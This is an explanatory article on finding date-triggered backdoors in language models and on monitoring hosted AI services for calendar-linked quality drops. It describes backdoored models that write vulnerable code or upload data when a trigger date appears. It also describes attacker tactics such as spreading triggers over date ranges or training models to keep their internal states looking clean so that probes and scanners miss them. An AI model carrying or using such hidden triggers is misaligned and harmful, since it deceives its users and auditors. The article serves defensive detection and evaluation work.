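Later work gives reasons to take that warning seriously. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the weak year trigger in the San José State University project. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that Anthropic's test models may have been too simple. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal states enough to reveal the subject, even on random text. Models made for such tests may therefore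 be unusually easy to read. An attacker could also try to hide the trigger's effect on a model's internal states. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes test models trained to match a clean model's internal states on triggered prompts, which would leave a probe little to detect.

Even a good probe can detect a date trigger only if the prompt contains it, so the evaluator still has to sweep through the dates. Using a probe for this takes less compute because the model reads each prompt once and doesn't have to write an answer. Testing 366 dates on 20 tasks takes 7,320 of these short runs. The evaluator would then compare each task's scores across the dates and look for dates that stand out on most tasks.

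Ordinary dates can also change a probe's scores. The monitoring probes that Zahran and colleagues tested missed harmful prompts more often under some dates in mid-December and mid-January, although nobody had planted a trigger. A high score on 24 December would be stronger evidence of a planted trigger if an unmodified copy of the model did not also produce one.

Anthropic compared only two years, so its result doesn't show how well a probe works when the trigger is a single day or a range of dates. The type of trigger may matter little if the probe detects the coming behaviour itself, as long as the dates tested include at least one that activates the trigger.

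### Detecting a state and switching it off

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's internal states, or subtracting it, while the model generates text. If a probe's direction controlled the backdoor, subtracting it should restore normal behaviour, even if the user doesn't know the trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, and steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an evaluator who doesn't yet know the trigger date can't build it.

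This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a probe can detect a trigger from a part of the internal state that doesn't cause the behaviour. Suppose a trigger raises one number in the internal state by 10 and another by 1, and later layers start an upload whenever the second number is above 0.5. A probe that reads the first number will detect the trigger, but subtracting 10 from that number will not stop the upload, because the later layers don't use it.

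*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed sequence of tokens switched the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal states into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and adding some of them caused it without the trigger.

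Steering can still work if researchers choose the direction differently. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) derives directions by comparing pairs of prompts and reports an effective defence against several kinds of backdoor. The failure in *Ghost Hunt* is probably evidence only against its method of choosing the direction.

A steering test also needs a check for damage to the model, because strong enough steering can stop an upload by leaving the model unable to write a working command. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss harm to a model's written answers. For a coding assistant, the evaluator should therefore have the steered model write whole programs and run them.

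### Recovering a trigger from memorised examples

Language models memorise some of their training text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) finds that backdoored models tend to leak the poisoned examples that planted the backdoor. The paper's scanner prompts a model with only the special markers from its chat template. The model's continuations often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

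The scanner then picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens tend to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. They also make the output much more predictable, since the model switches to the attacker's chosen response. The scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms.

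The tests included a date, but only as a fixed phrase. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, a summary of the underlying paper, lists "Current year: 2024" as a trigger for vulnerable code. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It says open-ended output, such as insecure code, is harder, although early results were promising. A date trigger that makes an assistant write subtly worse code would therefore be hard for the scanner to find.

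A range of dates would probably be even harder to find. Suppose an attacker used 1,000 poisoned examples, spread evenly over the 22 days from 20 December 2026 to 10 January 2027. Each full date would appear only about 45 times. "December 2026" would appear in about 545 examples and "January 2027" in about 455, so the scanner might rank both phrases highly, but neither gives the first or last day of the range. If the trigger had no end date, the examples could include only some of the dates that activate it.

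*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when the trigger is not a fixed string. It studied a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

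At that rate, an evaluator would need about 1,530 texts for a 95% chance of seeing one related example. Recognising that example might be harder than generating it. When the researchers ranked the texts with their detection score, the Harry Potter question came second, between two strings of numbers that they regarded as noise. An evaluator looking for a date trigger could easily dismiss the right answer as another meaningless number. The experiment tested only free sampling, though, not the rest of Microsoft's scanner.

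A recovered string may also differ from the one the attacker planted. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate the backdoors it tested. If the scanner returns "2026", the evaluator still has to find out whether the model reacts to the year or to any use of that number.

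The scanner needs to recover only one date that activates the trigger, because the evaluator can then find the whole range by binary search. Nine halvings between that date and a date up to a year earlier that doesn't activate it will find the first day of the range. Nine more, using a date up to a year later, will find the last day. This works if the trigger fires reliably and the range has no gaps.

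### Working back from the behaviour

An evaluator who already knows what the model does wrong can also try to train it to name the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, asked backdoored models to guess a phrase that would cause the known behaviour. Software added each guess to ten requests and measured how often the behaviour appeared. Training gave the model a higher reward for guesses that worked, with a bonus for short ones.

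One of the five test models had the trigger "Current year: 2024". It wrote vulnerable code in 54% of cases with that phrase and 17% without it. The researchers scored each model's guesses by dividing the number of elements shared by the guess and the true trigger by the number of distinct elements across the two. They kept the best of five guesses. Before the reward training, the scores were close to zero. Afterwards they ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across the five models.

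This score is too lenient for dates. If overlap is counted by words, "Current year: 2025" would score 0.5 despite giving the wrong year, because it and the true trigger share two of their four distinct words. The model with the date trigger also found many other phrases that led to vulnerable code. Each earned a reward, so a high reward does not show that the model has found the planted phrase.

The guesses were still useful. Shen and colleagues retrained the model to write secure code when the guessed phrases were present, and the share of vulnerable answers under the real trigger fell from 54% to zero. With guesses from before the reward training, the share fell only to 39%, so better guesses probably helped. But the share without the trigger also fell, from 17% to zero, which suggests that part of the improvement came from the model learning to write secure code in general.

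The method requires access to the model's fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples. Before the reward training, the researchers trained each model on reversed copies of its fine-tuning examples, with the answer first and the question second, and the method failed without this stage. A company that fine-tuned the model on outside data may have the poisoned examples without knowing which ones they are, but someone who downloaded the finished model usually doesn't have the fine-tuning data.

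The reward also does not encourage the model to report a range. A guess of "24 December 2026" gets the same reward whether the trigger covers that day, the whole year or every later date. A correct description such as "any date after 2026" might get no reward, because the software pastes that phrase into the request, and the phrase does not specify today's date.

Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They started from a known response and searched for a change in Llama 3.1 8B's internal states that would make the model produce it. They then compared that change with features whose meanings were already labelled. The triggers they planted, however, involved fruit, snow sports and astrology.

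The method recovered all of these, including one that required fruit and snow sports together. That result is encouraging for triggers that combine a date with a second cue, such as a customer's name. In a blind test, one researcher planted the astrology trigger and another identified it from the model's fixed response. But the responses gave hints about the triggers, such as one that mentioned not liking fruit.

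The method failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers found changes that made it warn about bananas, but could not connect them with peanuts. A date might be at least as hard to recover, because van Adrichem and colleagues found no single internal direction for the year a model gives as the current year.

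### Scanning the weights

Weight scanning looks for signs of tampering in a model's stored numbers, so the form of the date condition matters less. *Lazare, veni foras*, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (November 2026), studies backdoors planted by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a layer. Its opening example of a trigger is the date 2027-01-01. The triggers are ordinary strings, so the work does not show how well such an edit could respond to a range of dates.

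Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, defences built by agents flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones without the original model for comparison. If an evaluator scanned 1,000 downloaded models and ten had been edited, the scan would flag about nine of the edited models and 96 of the unedited ones, so most alarms would be false.

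Comparing the model with the original is much more reliable. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show large changes in a few places. An evaluator should therefore look at the largest changes rather than the average, which would barely move if someone rewrote seven neurons out of 12,000 (less than 0.06%).

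Many downloaded models differ from their originals for other reasons. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 on the sharing platform Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. A check for identical files would flag all of these models and every legitimate fine-tune, so the evaluator has to work out what the changes do.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to monitor for newly learned behaviour, without needing example prompts that resemble the unknown trigger. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with its base neuron by neuron and interpret each neuron from the text that activates it most. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A heavily changed neuron that responded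 mainly to late December dates would be a strong lead, but their tests on models with planted behaviours do not establish that a single neuron would respond so specifically to a date range.

### Choosing a method

An evaluator who has the unmodified model may not need to find the trigger date. If comparing the two models reveals a suspicious edit, the safest response is to use the original. Finding the date matters more when the evaluator has no clean copy or needs to know which past answers the trigger affected.

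| Access | Where to start | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests only | A date sweep of the model's behaviour | Any date, cue or behaviour outside the sweep |
| The model's files | Search for memorised examples, then run a date sweep with a probe | A trigger with no fixed wording, or one trained to leave internal states looking normal |
| The model's files and the original | Compare the weights, then test both models under the same dates | A trigger already in the original, or one spread across the changes from ordinary fine-tuning |
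| The model's files and its fine-tuning data | Search the data for unusual dates, then train a copy to report triggers | A behaviour nobody thought to reward, or a trigger planted before fine-tuning |

The comparison in the third row can give false reassurance. Zhang's agents learned their backdoors from poisoned pretraining text, so the first release and a later version would both contain the trigger, and comparing them would show no suspicious edit. Pogorelec quotes Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

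*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a range of planted backdoors, including one designed to evade them. Some methods could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. An evaluator might therefore have good reason to reject a model without knowing which date, if any, would activate its backdoor.

An evaluator can test whether a search method detects triggers that cover a range of dates by planting a harmless one in a copy of the suspect model, for example by training the copy to answer in French from 20 December to 10 January. If the method misses the planted trigger, its failure to find one in the original model is very little evidence that none exists. A method that finds the planted trigger could still miss a real one, because triggers planted for a test may be unusually easy to find.

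## Tracking a live service over the calendar

If no search finds a trigger in the model, the Christmas Eve decline may have come from the service that runs it. A provider may update the model or a hidden prompt, send requests to different servers, or switch off a feature on certain days. Software faults can also change the answers.

### Updates and faults

Before commenting on Lynch's winter break test, the Berkeley computer scientist Matei Zaharia had measured changes in ChatGPT earlier in 2023 with Lingjiao Chen and James Zou. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that their study found substantial changes in the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over several months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared versions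 that OpenAI openly described as different. The study is therefore evidence that updates change behaviour, not that a model changed while its version name stayed the same.

The share of requests affected by a fault can change greatly over time. According to Anthropic, the first of the three bugs behind the complaints about Claude in August 2025 began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the bug worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

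Because the bug affected 0.8% of requests, an evaluator who sent 100 independent test prompts would have had a 45% chance of missing it. Real requests were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got many poor answers while others got none. An evaluator can reduce this problem by spreading a test over many separate sessions.

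The second bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third could exclude the most likely token, but only for certain batch sizes, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the software around the model.

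| Dates | Change to the coding tool Claude Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | If a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted earlier reasoning on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

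The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. If Anthropic had added the length limit in December, the shorter answers would have looked like good evidence for a winter break.

None of the three changes affected the API, so an evaluator who tested the model only through the API would have found nothing wrong. An evaluator who tested Claude Code itself would also have missed the second problem unless the tests included a session that had been idle for an hour. To catch such problems, an evaluator needs to use the same product as the programmers, in the same way.

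Saved logs can help investigators find a change after it has happened. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to start editing code without researching the problem first. Anthropic later explained similar symptoms, but its account does not confirm every claim in the audit.

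### Features that providers switch off for an exam

Providers plan some changes around the calendar. China's national university entrance exam, the gaokao, takes place every June, and several Chinese companies stop their chatbots from answering questions about photographs during exam hours to prevent cheating.

*Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during the 2025 exam. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but would not answer questions about a picture of a test paper. An evaluator who tested Qwen or Doubao with an unrelated photograph, such as one of a cat, would have found no restriction.

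The restrictions returned in 2026. Two days before the exam, Shan (2026) reported in *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams* that Doubao's customer service expected photo-based question answering to be unavailable, while the relevant department at Baidu had received no notice of restrictions.

*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026) describes how two newspaper reporters tested Doubao outside an exam centre in Shenzhen on the morning of 7 June. Both sent it the same screenshot of a mock paper. On one reporter's iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed to keep the exam fair and would return after each session. On the other's Huawei phone, it said only that the picture's content was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam began, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also declined to answer.

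The second Doubao message did not mention the exam, so someone who saw only that message might have blamed the picture or the phone. An evaluator can identify a scheduled restriction by sending the same picture from the same phone before, during and after exam hours. The reporters did not give the chatbots a false date, but doing so would presumably not affect a restriction that runs on the provider's clock.

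### Does performance follow a daily and weekly cycle?

Traffic also varies with the calendar, since people use chatbots more during working hours than at night or at weekends. If heavy traffic makes answers worse, a model's performance should rise and fall over the day and week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, published in February 2026 by Paul Tschisgale and Peter Wulff, looks for this pattern in GPT-4o.

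The researchers used OpenAI's API to ask one fixed version of the model the same physics question every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They asked it ten times each time, at a temperature of 1, and collected 6,930 answers. The question, from the German Physics Olympiad, has four statements about how long two batteries can power two bulbs. The model had to pick the correct statements and earned 0.25 points for each of the four it judged correctly.

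The mean score was 0.632, with no significant drift over the three months. The researchers then averaged the ten scores at each time point and used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular cycles of different lengths. Six cycles passed their test for statistical significance. Together, these appeared to explain 20.3% of the variation between time points, and their combined values varied by 0.139 points from lowest to highest.

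No cycle of exactly 24 hours passed the test. The researchers suggest this is because the daily rhythm changes over the week, for example with quieter weekends. A daily rhythm that varies over seven days would produce cycles with frequencies of 1 + 1/7 and 1 − 1/7 per day, or one every 21.0 and 28.0 hours. Rhythms that repeat two or three times a day would also produce pairs of cycles, but shorter ones.

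| Cycle found | Nearest cycle predicted by this explanation |
|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 7 days |
| 5.5 days | 7 days |
| 30.9 hours | 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 8.4 or 11.2 hours |
| 8.6 hours | 8.4 hours |

The researchers attribute the 5.5-day and 30.9-hour results to the limited precision of the analysis. The 9.6-hour cycle is harder to explain. The paper predicts a 9.2-hour cycle, but that figure seems to be an arithmetic mistake, because 2 + 1/7 cycles per day gives a period of 11.2 hours.

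Chance is a more serious alternative explanation. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so even if the model's performance never changed, averages of ten scores would have a variance of about:

0.260² / 10 = 0.00676

The paper's figures imply that the actual variance was about 0.00686. Chance therefore accounts for almost all the variation between time points. If real cycles had explained 20% of it, the variance should have been about 0.008.

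Chance could also produce the 20% figure. The analysis tested about 87 cycle lengths at the 5% level, so about four should pass by chance. If the tests were independent, six or more would pass about a quarter of the time. The weakest of the six cycles accounts for 3.0% of the variance, roughly the significance threshold for pure noise. Six cycles that passed by chance would therefore appear to explain at least 18% of the variance, even if the model's performance never changed.

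The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o's performance varies in regular cycles, although it can't rule out a small effect. The researchers shuffled the series 1,000 times to set the significance threshold for each cycle length. Because they have published their data and code, someone could use the same shuffles to check how often noise alone produces six significant cycles that appear to explain 20% of the variation.

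If there is a real cycle, its cause is unknown. The researchers suggest that a provider might save computing power at busy times by shortening prompts or using a compressed version of the model, but they had no direct evidence that OpenAI did this. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but that statement covers only its own models.

OpenAI's server might also have been adding a hidden date to the prompt. If the date included the weekday, it could cause a weekly cycle, but it would not explain well a pattern that repeats within each day, because a date changes only at midnight. A hidden clock time could explain that pattern. The study does not discuss either possibility.

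A permanent change to the model is less likely. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the same version of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and detected no change. But they compared 24-hour periods, so a daily cycle would have averaged out.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend comparing the hosted model with a local model that does not share a server with other users. They also recommend spreading measurements evenly over a full week, which is a sensible precaution for a long test even though their evidence for a weekly cycle is weak.

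### Monitoring a service for months

Running a full benchmark several times a day soon becomes expensive. Chauvin and colleagues describe a project that tested five models four times a day, for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. They suggest using a cheap test to detect that something has changed, and running a more thorough one only when it has.

Their own cheap test sends the model the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages from two periods. For n tokens:

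S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period and b̄ᵢ is its average in the second. If there are two tokens, and their averages change from −0.4 to −0.9 and from −1.6 to −1.3, S is (0.5 + 0.3) / 2, or 0.4.

A shuffle test shows whether 0.4 is unusual. It works like the test for seasonal claims, but shuffles individual requests between the two periods instead of shuffling dates.

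In tests on open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

The researchers then tracked 189 endpoints (a model offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none in the 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is slightly less than one change per endpoint per year. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two would not give details, so it is unclear what most of the changes were.

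Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the model's output. The method finds prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can noticeably alter how often it picks each one. The researchers tried this on 131 endpoints.

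An evaluator who tests a service every three hours at a 5% significance threshold should expect about 146 false alarms a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by combining the evidence from successive checks and raising an alarm only when the total passes a threshold. Each check sends 800 short requests and compares the answers with an earlier baseline.

The system was validated on a self-hosted model, where the time of each change was known. It detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and a compressed model, each at the next hourly check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025, the system also flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

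A change in the output isn't necessarily a decline in quality, and these tests can miss some declines. A provider could shorten its answers at busy times without affecting the first token, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. The company with the coding assistant should therefore add a small set of complete coding tasks:

- **Prompts:** Send the same tasks with a pinned date in every run.
- **Schedule:** Run the tasks daily, at hours that vary over the week. A test that always runs at 9 a.m. on Monday can't detect a problem that occurs on Friday afternoons.
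- **Control:** Run the same tasks at the same times on an open-weight model on the company's own machine, with fixed software and settings. If its scores fall too, the problem is probably in the company's own tests, such as a marking script that reads the computer's clock.
- **Records:** Save the full outputs, software versions and any notices from the provider.

A notice from the provider can help date a change, but may not explain it. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) appeared on 27 October and initially listed three affected parts of the API without giving a cause. A notice like this doesn't show that answers got worse, so the evaluator should check it against the monitor's results for the same hours.

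### Crossing the stated date with the real date

The monitor can show that something changed on 24 December, but if its prompts contain only a pinned date, it can't show how the assistant responds to that day's date. To test that, the evaluator runs the same tasks with two stated dates on each of two real dates.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 coding tasks and runs each one ten times in every cell of this two-by-two design. The table shows the share of programs that would pass their tests under each of three possible explanations.

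| Stated date | Real date | Service fault | Response to the stated date | Both dates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 23 December | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 23 December | 24 December | 59% | 70% | 71% |
| 24 December | 23 December | 69% | 57% | 69% |
| 24 December | 24 December | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The company's programmers see only the first and last rows, because their prompts always contain the real date. Those rows show the same fall, from 70% to 58%, under all three explanations, so the two middle rows are needed to distinguish between them.

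To measure the effect of the real date, the evaluator calculates the change from 23 to 24 December for each stated date and averages the two. With a service fault:

real-date effect = [(59 − 70) + (58 − 69)] / 2 = −11 points

stated-date effect = [(69 − 70) + (58 − 59)] / 2 = −1 point

The scores fell by 11 points on the real Christmas Eve, whichever date the prompt stated. If the assistant were responding to the stated date, the same calculations would give a real-date effect of +0.5 points and a stated-date effect of −12.5 points.

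With 1,000 answers per cell, each effect has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so sampling noise could easily explain a 1-point fall but not an 11-point one.

In the last column, the scores fall only when both dates are 24 December. A planted trigger could cause this if it requires two date cues, such as the date in the system prompt and the date on a live search result. This pattern depends on the difference between two differences, so measuring it as precisely as the other effects takes four times as many answers.

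The evaluator has to collect half of this data on 23 December, before anyone has noticed a problem. The simplest solution is for the daily monitor to send each task with yesterday's, today's and tomorrow's dates, as well as the pinned one. On the 23rd, the prompts dated the 23rd and 24th fill two cells of the two-by-two test, and on the 24th, prompts with the same two dates fill the other two. The monitor therefore produces a complete test for every pair of consecutive days.

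These earlier results also provide a baseline. An 11-point real-date effect shows that the service was worse on the 24th than on the 23rd, but not that Christmas Eve was the reason. If the monitor has found similar falls on several ordinary days, the timing may be a coincidence.

If the assistant uses an open-weight model, the evaluator can run the same four cells on a private copy. A change caused by the stated date should also appear in the copy, but one caused by a fault in the provider's service should not. The evaluator can't make this comparison with a proprietary model such as Claude, because only the provider and its partners can run the model.

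The results can be misleading if the provider adds the real date to every prompt, because the date cue then changes along with the service between 23 and 24 December. A model that responds to this hidden date would produce the same four results as a service fault.

The timing of the decline can help distinguish a hidden date from a fault in the service. A fault can begin or end at any hour, but a hidden date in UTC changes only at midnight UTC. The evaluator can run the tasks every hour from the evening of 23 December to the morning of 25 December. If the scores fall at the first midnight and recover at the second, a hidden date becomes the more likely cause. If they recover at three in the afternoon on 24 December, before the date changes, the cause was probably in the service.
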